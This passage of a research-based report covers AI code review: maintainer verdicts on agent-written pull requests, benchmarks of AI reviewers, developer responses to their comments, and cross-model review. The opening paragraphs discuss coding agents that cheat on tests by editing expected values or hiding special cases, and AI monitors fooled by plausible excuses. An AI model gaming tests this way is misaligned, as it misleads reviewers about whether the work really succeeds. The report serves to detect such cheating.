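A person can also read every change to an existing test, including deletions. In Dipongkor and colleagues' data, 1,500 of the 4,882 pull requests modified existing tests, so this would apply to about three in ten. Most of those edits are probably legitimate, since tests have to change when requirements do.

The experiments on ImpossibleBench and Vaid's teams didn't measure the effect of this reading. Like Meta's catching tests, it has the advantage of showing the reviewer the old and new expectations together. If an edit changes a test's expected price for a 100-dollar order from 90 to 100 dollars and nobody can point to a new rule that explains it, the edit should not be merged.

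To find a special case hidden in the code, which the test edits won't reveal, a reviewer can look for values that appear in both the code and the tests but that the requirement doesn't explain. The code for the shop's new discount needs 500 as a threshold, but it shouldn't have a line that applies only to orders of exactly 500. Language models can help with the search, although those that Zhong and colleagues tried caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating in project tasks. The models sometimes accepted a plausible excuse, such as the need to stay compatible with older versions.

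### What independent tests leave out

Even when an agent passes somebody else's tests without cheating, its code may not be fit to merge. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 pull requests written by AI. The pull requests addressed issues from SWE-bench and had passed the benchmark's tests, which come from the projects themselves. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each one, without being told who or what had written it.

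People don't always agree about what to merge, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided every approval rate by this figure, so an agent with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Across all the tasks, the agents' average success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgment than by the tests. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

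Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which tests rarely check. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the issue, so the tests had missed real faults. It seems to be rare for tests to fail a valid change. When the maintainers looked at a small sample of changes that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues.

METR also estimated how long a task could be, in human working time, before an agent's success rate fell to 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on test results and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both estimates are rough because the benchmark contains few long tasks.

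The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work. METR expects that better instructions and feedback would fix many of the problems. But the maintainers had agreed to overlook missing tests, which made the agents' work look better than it would in an ordinary review.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, was the newest model in the study. Later models do better on FrontierCode, a benchmark that grades changes to real projects using hidden tests and checks of code quality. Digital Applied (2026) reports pass rates on the benchmark's harder tasks of 30.2% for Claude Fable 5, 14.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.4% for GPT-5.5. Those rates combine the tests with the quality checks, so they can't show whether the gap METR measured has narrowed.

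## What an AI reviewer finds and misses

The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed their tests, so someone still has to read the code. Many teams now have an AI reviewer read it first. The best AI reviewers find most of the known bugs in public projects, including many that people missed. They do worse on private code, and they still approve many incorrect changes that look right.

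### How an AI reviewer works

Suppose a developer opens a pull request that tidies up the shop's function but changes `>=` to `>` by mistake, as in the example of Meta's catching tests. An AI reviewer typically handles this in four steps, which Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*:

1. The tool starts when the pull request opens. It collects the changed lines, the code around them and sometimes a map of which parts of the project depend on each other.
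2. A language model reads this material and looks for problems. Here it might notice that an order of exactly 100 dollars used to get the discount and no longer does.
3. Some tools then remove findings that look like false alarms and rank the rest by severity.
4. The tool posts what remains, either beside the lines concerned or in one summary.

The simplest review tools send the changed lines to a model once. A review agent can also open other files, search the project and run commands. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, found that about 75% of such agents' steps were reading or searching, and only 8% ran any code. Running code sometimes helped. While reviewing a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the program, and found that it could extract video IDs from only two of the nine livestream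 pages tested.

AI reviewers usually find the right file but often fail to describe the bug correctly. Across six leading models, the agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but described the bug correctly in only 56.2%.

### What the reviewer doesn't know

The discount mistake is fairly easy to catch in this pull request because the reviewer can see both the old and the new condition. If the function had used `>` from the start, the reviewer would need to know the shop's rule to catch the mistake, just as a model writing tests would.

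An AI reviewer usually lacks information about the reason for a change, the team's unwritten conventions, and the team's plans. A colleague who knows that the shop will soon sell in euros might object to a threshold fixed in dollars, but nothing in the code would suggest that objection.

Zhang and colleagues give an example from the Lightning-AI project, where a human reviewer asked a contributor to write `os.getenv('COLAB_GPU')` instead of `IS_COLAB` to match the existing code. The convention was obvious to the maintainers but hard to infer from the change alone. Writing such conventions in a file that the agent reads may help.

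A written explanation can also mislead an AI reviewer. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model that Yang and colleagues tested approved the change. The models treated the explanation as a description of what the code did instead of checking the code against it.

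### Scoring a reviewer against human comments

Many benchmarks have scored AI reviewers by how closely their comments resemble human comments on the same change. A pull request to python-telegram-bot, a library for building chatbots, illustrates a problem with this method. The library represents a keyboard as a list of rows, each a list of buttons. To check for deeper nesting, the pull request added code that looked at `keyboard[0][0]`, the first item in the first row.

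A human reviewer objected that the code hadn't yet checked that the rows were lists. If the input is `[1]`, the first row is the number 1, which has no first item, so the program crashes instead of rejecting the input. Codex's comment contained the same objection and listed two more inputs that could cause trouble, `[]` and `[[]]`. But the two comments shared so little wording that they scored 0 out of 100 on one standard measure of overlap and 7 on another. Even on a measure meant to capture similar meaning, they scored only 55.

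Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called c-CRAB that uses tests instead. For each human comment, a model wrote a test that failed on the original pull request and passed once the author had fixed the problem. For the keyboard, the test amounts to this:

```python
assert check_keyboard_type([1]) is False
```

The benchmark scores an AI reviewer by giving the reviewer's comments to a coding agent, which revises the code. The reviewer gets credit if the test then passes, as it did after Codex's comment about the keyboard. The team started with 1,313 human comments and kept the 234 that it could turn into tests and that the coding agent could resolve when given the comment.

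| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Tests passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% |
| All four together | 19.2 | 41.5% |

The 41.5% measures agreement with human reviewers. Those reviewers would score 100% because the tests come from their own comments, and an AI reviewer gets no credit for finding a serious bug they missed. Two of the researchers read 92 of the AI comments and judged 84% useful, so the tools were mostly raising other valid points.

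Some of the tests are also too strict to show whether a reviewer found the problem. About 82% of the tests check the code's text without running it. In a change to the analytics product PostHog, for example, a human reviewer wanted to replace a field limited to 200 characters with a `TextField`, which has no such limit. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested raising it to 400. The test checked for `TextField`, so it failed. The human's solution was better, but Claude Code had found the problem. Of the 42 tests that do run the code, three of the four tools each passed 38% and Devin passed 31%.

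### Bugs that people missed

Yang and colleagues scored AI reviewers against confirmed bugs instead of human comments. They collected 1,000 bugs from 98 public projects. Human reviewers had caught half of these before the change was merged, and the rest were reported and fixed later. Agents reviewed the original changes without being told that there was a bug, and a panel of three models decided whether any of an agent's top five comments described it.

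| Model | Bugs that human reviewers caught | Bugs found only after merging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |

The last column is strong evidence for AI review, because all of those bugs had escaped whatever human review the change received. Claude Opus 5 found nearly two thirds of them, and its reviews cost about three dollars and took ten minutes on average. The best result across both kinds of bug rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months.

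People and Claude Opus 5 together caught 82.1% of the bugs, but this figure depends on how the team built the benchmark. The team chose equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and bugs that people had missed, and the model caught 64.2% of the missed ones. A different mix would give a different total, and the benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody has discovered yet.

The benchmark doesn't measure how many false alarms the agents raised, because every change in it contained a bug and the team counted only whether the agent found it. The models may also have seen some of the public projects' bug fixes during training. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of the Copilot tool that ran the reviews.

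Detection fell by up to 25.5% on 800 similar tasks from two very large private repositories at one company. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects, and this difference accounted for about a fifth of the drop. Agents also did worse on large changes, on changes that mixed several kinds of file, and on pull requests that were themselves bug fixes. When reviewing a bug fix, an agent may concentrate on whether the fix works and overlook what else it breaks.

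The figure was much lower in another recent benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), where the best systems found about a third of 174 known defects. Most of these systems used older or smaller models, such as GPT-5.2, and worked from the changed lines without exploring the project, which probably explains much of the difference. The benchmark also included Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google. By the benchmark's measure, 78% of the tool's comments were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged the tool by reading its comments would greatly overestimate how many defects it catches.

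### Wrong changes that AI reviewers approve

Some teams use an AI reviewer as a gate that must approve or reject each change. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested this with 90 changes that agents had written for the web framework Django. All 90 passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but the researchers classified 55 as wrong after using stronger tests and checking every case.

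Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change at several effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests.

| Model | Wrong changes approved at low effort | Wrong changes approved at high effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

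The models were much better at recognising correct changes. Across all settings, they rejected a correct change in 27 of 315 reviews, or 9%.

A team would still have to check the rejections. By the researchers' count, the stronger tests reject about 17 of every 100 agent-written Django changes that pass the ordinary tests. Suppose Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 100 such changes at high effort and rejected correct ones at the average rate of 9%. It would reject about nine of the 17 wrong changes and approve the other eight, and it would also reject about seven correct ones.

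At roughly nine cents per review, Opus may still be good value. The results may also understate the models' performance. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original issue may not have required the behaviour that the stronger test checked, so approving them wasn't clearly a mistake. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses AI to review every change, so they had no obvious reason to make the models look bad.

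### What people and AI reviewers comment on

Finding bugs is only part of what human reviewers do. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and used a language model to classify the first comment in each. More than 95% of the AI comments suggested a code improvement or reported a defect.

People made many comments of this kind too, but in 31% of their comments on human-written code, they were trying to understand it. One reviewer asked, "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" In another 4% to 6%, reviewers shared knowledge, for example by pointing the author to an existing file that showed how to set something up.

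Comments made to understand a change led to the most discussion. On human-written code, 69% of them received at least one further comment, compared with about 15% of AI reviewers' opening comments. The reviewer learns the reason for the change from the code's author, while an AI reviewer often lacks this information but hardly ever asks for it. An author who can't give a good answer may also realise that the change isn't needed.

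AI comments contained about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) for each line of code under review, compared with 4 for human comments. When the researchers read 100 comments closely, they found that AI and human reviewers identified the same sorts of problems and proposed the same sorts of fixes. The AI comments also included titles, severity labels, citations of style rules and lists of other files to update, all of which take time to read. Developers adopted AI suggestions much less often than human ones.

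The benchmarks suggest a similar split between the problems that AI tools and people catch. The four tools in c-CRAB commented more often than people on unusual inputs and testing, and less often on design, documentation and maintainability. In Yang and colleagues' data, people were better than agents at catching maintainability problems but worse at catching severe bugs. The evidence on testing is mixed, because AI reviewers in the 300 open-source projects rarely mentioned it. The studies used different tools and categories, which may explain the disagreement.

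Agents' pull requests seem to need some review comments that depend on knowing the task. Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, found that 10% of about 19,000 review comments on such pull requests were about undoing or restoring something. A reviewer can only object to an unnecessary change if they know what the developer wanted.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) cites an industry claim that 80% of pull requests need no human comments. In its own data, projects merged 45% of the pull requests that only AI had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. Neither figure is a good measure of review quality. A pull request without human comments may still contain a bug, and one that no person looked at may have gone unmerged because nobody was interested in it.

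### AI review of AI-written code

AI reviewers increasingly read code that agents wrote. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by agents, of which 248,641 received at least one AI review. There were fewer than 100 such cases in the first quarter of 2025 and about 80,000 in the third.

The same product wrote and reviewed the code in 208,145 of these pull requests. A different product reviewed 45,269, and a few thousand had both kinds of review. The split seems to depend largely on what each company offers. Of the Copilot pull requests with an AI review, 96% had one from Copilot itself, while other products reviewed nearly all of Claude Code's.

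Comment counts show no sign that products go easy on their own work. Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q each left 58% to 65% more comments per pull request on their own code than on other products' code, though most of the difference came from a small number of heavily criticised pull requests. The two groups may also have differed in size and difficulty. A reviewer can also leave many comments and still miss the same bug that the author missed.

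Selvanayagam and Ghaleb couldn't test whether the products made the same mistakes because they didn't know which bugs the code contained or which model each product used. Two products may run on the same model.

### Whether a second model makes different mistakes

If a coding agent misreads "from 100 dollars" as "more than 100 dollars", a reviewer based on the same model may do the same. In *The End of Code Review* (2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus argues that agents should replace human review for most changes, but accepts that such shared mistakes are a risk. He suggests using several independent agents, possibly based on different models, and merging a change only if they all approve it. How well this works depends on how often different models miss the same faults.

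*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how much AI reviewers' findings overlap, using 150 errors planted in 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. A fresh session of Opus 4.6 found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 57%. Two fresh sessions of Opus 4.6 together found 64, or 43%.

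These numbers also show how far the two models were from making independent mistakes. The original model missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If the misses had been unrelated, the number that both missed would have been about

150 × (94 ÷ 150) × (86 ÷ 150) ≈ 54.

Both models missed the same 65 errors, perhaps because some errors are hard for any model to find. Requiring both to approve the work would have let all 65 through.

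The result is suggestive at best, partly because the mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, not because it is a different model. On the 29 pieces where a comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which isn't a statistically significant difference. Song also warns that the records of the same-model reviews can't be checked against the model's original output, and that a program matched the findings to the errors without a human check.

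*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared self-review with cross-review on 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a solution, then either the same model or a different one read it and submitted a final version without running any code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
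| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Review by a different model helped when the reviewer was the stronger of the two and did harm when it was the weaker. GPT-5.5 gained a good deal from reviewing its own work, so self-review can also be useful. For a team choosing a reviewer, the model's ability probably matters more than which company made it.

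How a team sets up the review also matters. In Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a review in a fresh session did better than a second review in the session that had produced the work, and starting a fresh session is easy. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) let a separate reviewer inspect an agent's work and run its own checks, and the agent could then revise. Across seven models, this raised success on a set of command-line tasks by 6 to 10 percentage points on average. Reviewers that could see how the agent had worked helped more than those that saw only its changes. Results were also slightly better when the reviewer started from the task rather than from the agent's claims about what it had done.

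In the contest experiment, the reviewer rewrote the solution itself, so a mistaken objection could break working code. If the reviewer posts comments instead, the author can reject the mistaken ones, but a coding agent may not. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), two Claude models received GitHub Copilot's comments on five faultless pull requests. Each model still edited the code in 12 of 15 runs.

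## Sorting an AI reviewer's comments

Coding agents may change correct code in response to a comment, so someone has to sort an AI reviewer's comments before anyone acts on them. Developers who answer such comments reject more than half of them. Rejecting a wrong comment takes a few minutes but avoids the risk of adding a bug to working code.

### Four questions for each comment

Suppose the pull request that tidies up the discount function, and changes `>=` to `>` by mistake, receives three comments from an AI reviewer:

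- "An order of exactly 100 used to get the discount and no longer does. Use `order_total > 99`."
- "An empty basket has a total of `None`, so this comparison will crash. Return 0 in that case." (`None` is Python's value for missing data.)
- "The function hard-codes the 10% rate. Load it from a settings file so that it can change without a new release."

The developer can ask four questions about each one:

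1. Is the claim true of this code?
2. Can an input or a failing test show it?
3. Does it matter for this change?
4. Does the proposed fix break anything else?

The comment about the 100-dollar order is correct. The old and new conditions treat that order differently, and the test `assert amount_due(100) == 90` fails on the new code. This matters because a change meant only to tidy the function has altered a price. But the proposed fix, `order_total > 99`, is wrong because it discounts an order of 99.50, which the shop's rule doesn't allow. The test above doesn't catch this error, and neither does a test that an order of 99 dollars costs 99. The developer should accept the claim, reject the fix and restore `>=`.

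The comment about empty baskets is false. Calling `amount_due(None)` does crash, but the code that adds up the basket returns 0 when the basket is empty, so the function never receives `None`. A failing input supports a comment only if the program can produce that input. If the fix were applied and a later fault gave a full basket a total of `None`, the function would charge the customer nothing, and no error would alert the shop.

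The comment about the settings file is true but irrelevant to a change that only tidies the function. The developer can say so in the reply and, if the shop expects to change its rate, open a separate ticket.

Asking the third question first often saves time, since nobody needs to verify a claim that wouldn't matter if it were true. For some comments, the developer also needs to ask a colleague who knows the answer, for example whether the shop counts delivery towards the 100 dollars.

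### How developers respond

In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) paired 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, with developers' replies. The data came from 239 open-source projects between September 2023 and September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, by changing the code or opening a ticket, and rejected 56.3%. For the other 7.3%, they brought in a colleague to discuss the point.

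| Reason for rejection | Share of rejections | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The problem didn't exist | 43.3% | A warning about endless page loading, which the server already prevented |
| The developer had chosen a compromise | 23.7% | Missing error handling in a prototype |
| The developer preferred another style | 18.3% | An offer to shorten assertions that were already readable |
| The comment went beyond the pull request | 10.0% | A styling concern about a change that only reorganised a component |
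| Someone had already dealt with it | 4.7% | An outdated library that already had a ticket |

About a quarter of the comments that developers answered described problems that didn't exist. CodeRabbit was wrong about the code under review in 43% of these false alarms, and about how the wider system worked in another 43%. The false warning about page loading was labeled "Critical", so even a comment with a severe label can be wrong.

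Developers rejected comments about faulty behaviour and comments about maintainability at almost the same rate, but for different reasons. They called 35% of the comments on behaviour invalid, compared with 25% of those on maintainability. With maintainability comments, they more often agreed with the point but preferred their own approach.

These labels record what developers said, and developers can be wrong about bugs. A language model also sorted most of the replies, and it was told to count a reply as a rejection unless the reply agreed to act or addressed a colleague. A developer who only asked CodeRabbit a question would have counted as rejecting its comment. Acceptance rose by about half a percentage point a month over the two years, so the average probably understates the acceptance rate at the end.

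Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, found that developers responded much more favorably to 54,713 comments in 341 Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. The researchers also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 112 of them, the developer had written the code that way on purpose, and in 67 the suggestion was wrong. But in 114, the developer had accepted the suggestion without marking the comment as resolved.

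*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* measured noise in the comments on 98 pull requests that only automated tools had reviewed and that were closed without being merged. It used keywords and a manual check to classify comments about problems such as crashes, security holes, poor performance and hard-to-maintain code as signal, and the rest as noise. In 59 of the pull requests, signal made up no more than 30% of the comments, and 12 of the 13 tools averaged below 60% signal.

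The paper concludes that noise contributes to abandonment, but it doesn't report the same ratio for merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy. A GitHub security scanner had reviewed 36 of the 98, so the results aren't only about general reviewers. The keywords may also have missed useful comments such as "An order of exactly 100 no longer gets the discount", which mentions neither a crash nor security.

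### Why the rates differ

These studies counted different events. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), an older study, used the strictest measure, checking whether the change requested in a comment later appeared in the code.

| Study | What counted as success | Comments included | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues | The developer's reply agreed to act | Those with a reply | 36.4% |
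| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the comment as resolved | All those from three tools | 54.8% to 72.9% |
| Sun and colleagues | The code changed as the comment asked | Those from four older tools, in merged pull requests | 0.9% to 19.2% |

Developers replied to only 9% of CodeRabbit's comments in the projects that Lin and colleagues studied, so the replies give little indication of how many comments they acted on. The share could be anywhere from about 3%, if developers ignored every comment they didn't reply to, to 94%, if they applied all of those without replying.

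In Sun and colleagues' data, comments from tools that commented on particular lines led to changes 6.5% to 19.2% of the time, compared with at most 4.2% for tools that reviewed a whole file at once. Human comments in the same projects led to changes 60% of the time. Most of the AI tools ran on models that are now several generations old, so the gap between AI and human comments is probably smaller today.

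Company figures vary for similar reasons. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, cites figures from two companies. At Beko, a maker of home appliances, developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments. At Google, code authors addressed 7.5% of all reviewers' comments by applying an edit from a model, so that figure doesn't measure the quality of an AI reviewer's comments. Team rules can also raise the resolution rate regardless of the comments' quality, because a GitHub project can require developers to resolve every comment before merging.

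### What noise costs

If a developer takes *t* minutes to judge a comment and accepts a share *a* of them, each accepted comment costs

*t* ÷ *a* minutes.

At three minutes each, 100 comments take five hours. If the developer accepts 36 of them, that is about eight minutes per accepted comment. It would be about four minutes at Copilot's rate of 73%, and about 16 minutes at 19%, the best rate in Sun and colleagues' study.

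The three minutes are an assumption. In an experiment reported in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), people took between two and a half and three minutes on average to judge a whole small change, so a simple comment may need only seconds. A comment that requires a new test could take half an hour.

Eight minutes is worth spending on a comment that prevents an overcharge, but is a lot for one that corrects a spelling mistake. If only a quarter of the accepted comments concerned real faults, the time spent per real fault would be about 33 minutes. By comparison, engineers spent about 20 minutes on false alarms for each fault that Meta's catching tests found.

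A comment is worth checking when the chance that it is right, multiplied by the time it would save, exceeds the time needed to check it. If checking takes three minutes, a comment with a one-in-twenty chance of being right is worth checking when the fault would otherwise waste more than an hour. This rule easily justifies checking a warning that customers are paying the wrong price, but not a remark about a variable name.

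### Applying a suggestion to avoid an argument

Developers can also accept too many suggestions. On GitHub, a reviewer can attach replacement code that the author applies with a click, whereas rejecting a suggestion properly means finding out why it is wrong and writing a reply. A developer who wants to merge quickly may add a suggested check for `None` just to close the discussion.

In Cynthia and colleagues' data, developers acted on 75.5% of comments with ready-made code and 64.6% of those without it. This may be because the tools attach code when the problem is clear and the fix is simple, or because developers apply such code with less thought. The data can't separate the two explanations.

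There is little direct evidence of how much harm this does. The studies of acceptance counted replies, resolved comments or changed lines, and didn't check whether the accepted changes improved the code. The clearest measurements involve models, such as the contest experiment in which GPT-5.5 broke more of Claude Opus 4.7's solutions than it fixed. Lin and colleagues' results suggest the risk for people, since a developer who applied every comment in their data would have changed code to fix a nonexistent problem about one time in four.

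A team could measure how often the AI suggestions it applies do harm by picking 50 from last month and asking someone other than the original developer to check each one against the four questions. Any change that fails them is a candidate for removal.

### Explanations and trust

A detailed explanation might help a developer spot a bad suggestion, or it might make the suggestion more persuasive. Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of AI review on 34 people who knew Python. Each person judged nine real changes to a collection of algorithms, three with each kind of review, and could accept or reject the change whatever the AI recommended.

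| What the AI provided | Trust (out of 5) | Followed the recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| A recommendation with reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| The same, with explanations linked to lines of code | 3.99 | 77% |

People trusted the fullest explanations most but followed the shorter feedback most often. The difference between 89% and 77% wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and a programming error paired some changes with one kind of review more often than with another. Still, the participants' written reasons fit the pattern. Every response that questioned the AI's reasoning came from someone who had seen the fullest explanations. One participant overruled the AI's recommendation after noticing that the reasoning seemed to contradict it.

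In the experiment, the AI's recommendation always matched the project's decision, so by that standard it never gave bad advice. The results therefore can't show whether full explanations help people reject bad advice, which would be the main reason to want them. People didn't judge generated assertions any better when comments explained them. For a claim about how code behaves, an input the developer can run is likely to be more useful than another paragraph of reasoning.

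### Resolved does not mean repaired

Marking a comment as resolved closes the discussion but doesn't check the code. If the developer applies `order_total > 99`, the reviewer's example of a 100-dollar order comes out right, so the comment may be marked as resolved even though orders between 99 and 100 dollars wrongly get a discount.

Alenezi studied this problem with 441 artificial histories of small Python programs, in which the true state of each fault was known after every edit. Some edits fixed the fault completely. Others only changed the layout, fixed part of the fault or brought it back later. One simple method treated a comment as resolved once the commented lines had changed. At points where a fault was still present, this method called it resolved 72.9% of the time. The figure depends on the mix of edits Alenezi chose, so it isn't an estimate for GitHub, but it shows that an edited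 line is poor evidence of a repair.

Running the reviewer's own example after every edit reduced the error to 37%. Every partial fix still passed, because Alenezi had designed those fixes to pass that example. Adding two more checks for each comment cut the error to 11%, and adding four cut it to below 3%. For the discount, the extra checks might use orders of $99.50 and $100.50.

A later change can also undo a repair. Someone might move the discount condition to another file a month later and type `>` again, and the old comment would still be marked "resolved". In Alenezi's histories, a method that stopped checking after its first success missed every fault that came back. Repeating three checks per comment whenever relevant code changed caught 80% of these faults. A developer can get the same protection by adding the checks to the project's test suite, which already runs after every change.

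Two sets of checks, written independently to test whether the faults described in the same comments had been fixed, gave different results 7% of the time, mostly because the comment left the intended behaviour unclear. Alenezi also notes that Copilot can now resolve comments automatically, by a method that GitHub hasn't published. Until GitHub publishes the method, a developer should treat a comment that Copilot has resolved as unchecked.

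### Why acceptance is a poor target

A company that rewards its AI reviewer for accepted comments will probably get more comments that are easy to accept. In Cynthia and colleagues' study, developers acted on 84% of the comments that contained no explanation, a higher rate than for any group of comments with explanations. Nearly all of these unexplained comments were about things such as documentation, layout and names.

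A tool's acceptance rate doesn't measure how much its comments matter. Developers might accept nine of one tool's ten spelling corrections on the shop's code, but only three of another tool's ten claims about prices. If one of those three stops an overcharge, most shops would rather have the second tool. The acceptance rate also doesn't count the defects a tool misses. Gemini Code Assist's comments, for example, were mostly useful, but it missed most of the known defects.

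The acceptance rate for an AI reviewer's comments is more informative when a team compares two settings of the same tool on similar changes and looks separately at comments about the code's behaviour. The team should also record the minutes spent on comments, the confirmed faults the comments prevented, and the faults found after merging.

### Giving the reviewer written rules

An AI reviewer that knows a team's rules can make more relevant comments. *SGCR* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested this at HiThink Research in China, where experienced developers wrote 140 rules for Java code covering quality, security, performance and business logic. Developers adopted 117 of 279 comments (42%) from the system with the rules and 55 of 248 (22%) from the same model without them. If developers spent three minutes on each comment, the rules would cut the time spent per adopted comment from about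 14 minutes to seven.

The system reviews each change in two ways. In the first, several runs of the model check the code against the rules, and another model combines their findings. In the second, a model looks for problems without seeing the rules, and the system then retrieves any relevant rules and uses several more runs to confirm or reject each finding. The first review alone reached 37%, and the second alone reached 29%.

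Wang and colleagues used both because a model given a list of rules may treat it as a checklist and miss other problems, sometimes even ones the rules cover. The repeated runs may also explain part of the gain, since the model without rules apparently had only one attempt. Developers worried about the work of keeping the rules up to date. An outdated rule could lead to confident but wrong comments, for example if the shop lowered its threshold to 80 dollars and nobody changed the file.

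### Learning from past comments

A team's old review comments contain many rules that the team has never documented. GA technologies, a Japanese company, built a system called Kleene to extract them. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) followed the system for 65 days in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*. Kleene is designed to have a model review the same change up to three times without seeing the old comment, and to make a rule from the comment only if the model never raises the same point. This avoids storing advice that the model would give anyway.

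Of the 464 rules that had a chance to be useful, Kleene cited 259 as the basis for a comment. It showed developers comments based on 195 of them, and 94 led to a recorded code change. The study didn't compare Kleene with a version that had no rules, so it doesn't show whether the rules reduced noise.

The extracted rules also differed from what people had written. The researchers traced 56 clauses that later comments had cited and found that the original discussion stated only two of them outright. Sometimes the additions helped. One reviewer had asked for a limit on the number of IDs in a request, and the extracted rule added a warning about work that grows with each item. Two months later, that warning led to a fix in a loop that sent a notification for every record.

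A small test suggests that giving a model the old discussion may work nearly as well as giving it the rule. On ten code changes constructed for the test, all of which needed a comment, the model described the problem fully in three cases without help, in eight with the old discussion and in ten with the rule. The difference between eight and ten could easily be chance.

Deleting rules that Kleene has never cited is risky, because a rule about refunds may go unused for months and then prevent an expensive mistake. Asada and colleagues tried to predict which rules would be useful from features such as length. The top-ranked half contained 54% of the rules that later produced a visible comment, hardly better than the 49% expected from a random choice.

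Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject. The best one identified 87% of the rejected comments, but developers had accepted or discussed 32% of the comments it flagged. If it did equally well on 100 comments with the study's overall rejection rate, it would hide about 72, including 23 of the 44 that developers would accept or discuss. At three minutes per comment, that would save about three and a half hours. The filter is worthwhile only if the 23 lost comments are worth less than about nine minutes each on average, and missing a single overcharge could take up all the time saved.

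### Severity thresholds and proof

Many tools let a team hide comments below a chosen severity. Kleene does something similar by checking whether a problem could cause a fault or future maintenance work, whether it affects other people writing similar code, and whether the evidence would persuade the developer. It withheld half of its rule-based comments because they failed at least one of these checks. Nobody has checked how many of the withheld comments would have been useful.

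A threshold is only as reliable as the tool's estimate of the damage. An AI reviewer that has no sales data might rate the discount fault as minor because it affects only orders of exactly 100 dollars, even though the shop's most popular product is a 100-dollar gift card.

A team can also require the tool to support its comments with an input that produces the wrong result or a test that fails. This moves the second of the four questions from the developer to the tool, and c-CRAB's tests show that this is possible for some review comments. But the proof may rely on an input that the program never produces, as with `None`, so the developer still has to check for this.

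Requiring proof would also rule out many good comments. Almost a quarter of the comments developers accepted in Lin and colleagues' study concerned maintainability, including documentation and code structure, and a failing test can rarely demonstrate such problems. Faults that depend on timing are real but hard to reproduce. A sensible rule might require any claim that the code returns a wrong result to include an input that produces it, and any claim about style to cite a written rule or an existing example.

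Whichever filter a team uses, the team should keep the hidden comments and have someone read a random sample of them. Reading 20 is enough to reveal a problem if half of the hidden comments are useful, but not if only a few are. Even if all 20 are worthless, as many as 14% of the hidden comments could still be useful.

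## Why human approval becomes a formality

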